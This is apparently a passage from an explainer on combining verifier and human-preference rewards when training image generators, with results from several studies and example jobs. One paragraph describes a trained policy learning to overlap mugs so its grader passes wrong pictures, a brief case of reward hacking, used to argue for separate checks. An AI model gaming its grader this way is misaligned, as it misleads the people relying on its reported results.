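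Some checks should apply only to some prompts. Ban and colleagues had a language model sort their prompts by how much freedom they leave the artist. "Top down pixel trader space ship with no background" is strict, while "cat in red moccasins" is open. Penalising unrequested additions only for strict prompts gave a win rate of 64.2%, compared with 60.5% when the penalty applied to every prompt. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts and agreed with the model's division into strict and other prompts 89.5% of the time.

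A third approach gives each training prompt a tag that selects a single reward. In *PromptRL*, Wang and colleagues used GenEval's detector for some prompts, a text reader for others and PickScore for the rest. They normalised each reward separately, so they didn't need to choose weights. The table compares the one model trained this way with three models, each trained on a single reward.

| Training | GenEval | Text accuracy | PickScore |
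|---|---|---|---|
| A separate model for each reward | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One model for all three | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The losses are small for a single model that does all three jobs. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the PickScore difference of 0.11 means people would choose the specialist's picture about 53% of the time. But PickScore never grades the pictures for counting prompts, so nothing directly stops them from becoming ugly. The model has to carry over what it learned from other prompts. Wang and colleagues don't report human ratings, so it isn't clear how well this works.

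A developer can also change the rewards in stages. The published recipe for DiffusionNFT, another training method, has five stages and uses preference models and CLIP throughout. It adds GenEval in the second stage and text reading in the fourth. When Ban and colleagues tried the recipe on FLUX.2-dev, the trained model won only 29.0% of comparisons with the original generator. The recipe used different preference models and no prompt-specific checklist, so staging may not explain the low win rate.

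### What developers of image models report using

Published recipes differ in how much they rely on human preference. In the reinforcement learning for BLIP3o-NEXT, Chen and colleagues used only verifier rewards, which came from GenEval's grader for objects and an OCR model for text. They call for a better metric that balances image quality, instruction-following and human preference.

Qwen-Image, a much larger open model, was trained with a round of DPO followed by GRPO. The account of its training identifies these algorithms but not the graders used in the GRPO stage. "Trained with GRPO" could refer to a detector, a preference model or both, so a buyer who cares about exact counts needs to ask which was used.

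Ideogram-4 shows why a strong model may need several rewards. Ban and colleagues found that further training could badly damage its lettering, so they added a text-reading reward to every run. The model trained on preference and this reward won only 26.6% of comparisons with the original. Adding the checklist raised the win rate to 40.1%, and adding the check for unrequested additions raised it to 55.3%.

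### Three example jobs

**Product images with exact counts.** A shop wants pictures of boxed sets, and a picture of five mugs is useless if the box contains six. People can agree on the count, so a verifier should provide the main reward. If the policy rarely draws six mugs, partial credit for near misses can help early in training, and a stricter rule can replace it later. A KL penalty and a preference reward can keep the lighting and materials from getting worse, but the preference reward should count only when the number is right. Li and colleagues note that rewards computed from pixels can be mixed with others, so simple code could check for a plain white background.

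The shop should also check the finished pictures, preferably with a different grader. Suppose 80% of the policy's pictures are right, and the training grader passes 95% of the right ones and 10% of the wrong ones. About 2.6% of the pictures that pass are then wrong. If the policy has learned to overlap mugs in a way that makes the grader pass 50% of the wrong pictures, that share rises to 11.6%. The shop would need human labels on the trained policy's pictures to tell these two cases apart.

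Most of the value of a story's illustrations is in mood, composition and style, so human preference should count for more than verifier rewards. Public votes may be the wrong source of those preferences, though. When a prompt asked for the style of Elsa Beskow, a Swedish children's illustrator, Ban and colleagues' trained generator drifted towards photographic realism. The book's art director could instead choose between 256 pairs of sketches, which would take about 43 minutes at ten seconds a pair, and the developer could use Kao and colleagues' method to learn a weighted list from those choices. Whether that method can capture one person's taste is untested.

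A few facts still need checks, such as whether a heroine described with a red coat and a missing front tooth has both on every page. These checks work best when they only reject pictures that fail, because extra reward for a visible tooth gap could teach the model to draw too many close-ups of her mouth. The developer shouldn't penalise unrequested details in general, since an illustrator is supposed to invent some.

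Suppose a letting agency writes to tenants about deductions from their deposits. Each letter must state the amount, the reason and the deadline for disputing it, and must not threaten action the agency has no right to take. Code can compare the amount and date with the agency's records. A language-model judge can check the reason and look for threats, using criteria written by a lawyer. The reward should require all of these, because a friendly tone can't make up for a missing deadline. Among the letters that pass, a preference reward can favour those that tenants find clear and polite.

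If the law prescribes a paragraph word for word, a template should insert it, because a template can get it right every time and a trained policy would only be likely to. The deadline should come from the agency's records for the same reason, and because a policy trained on last year's rules may keep writing last year's deadline. The code checks should run on every letter before it goes out, and a lawyer should regularly read a random sample that includes letters every grader has passed.
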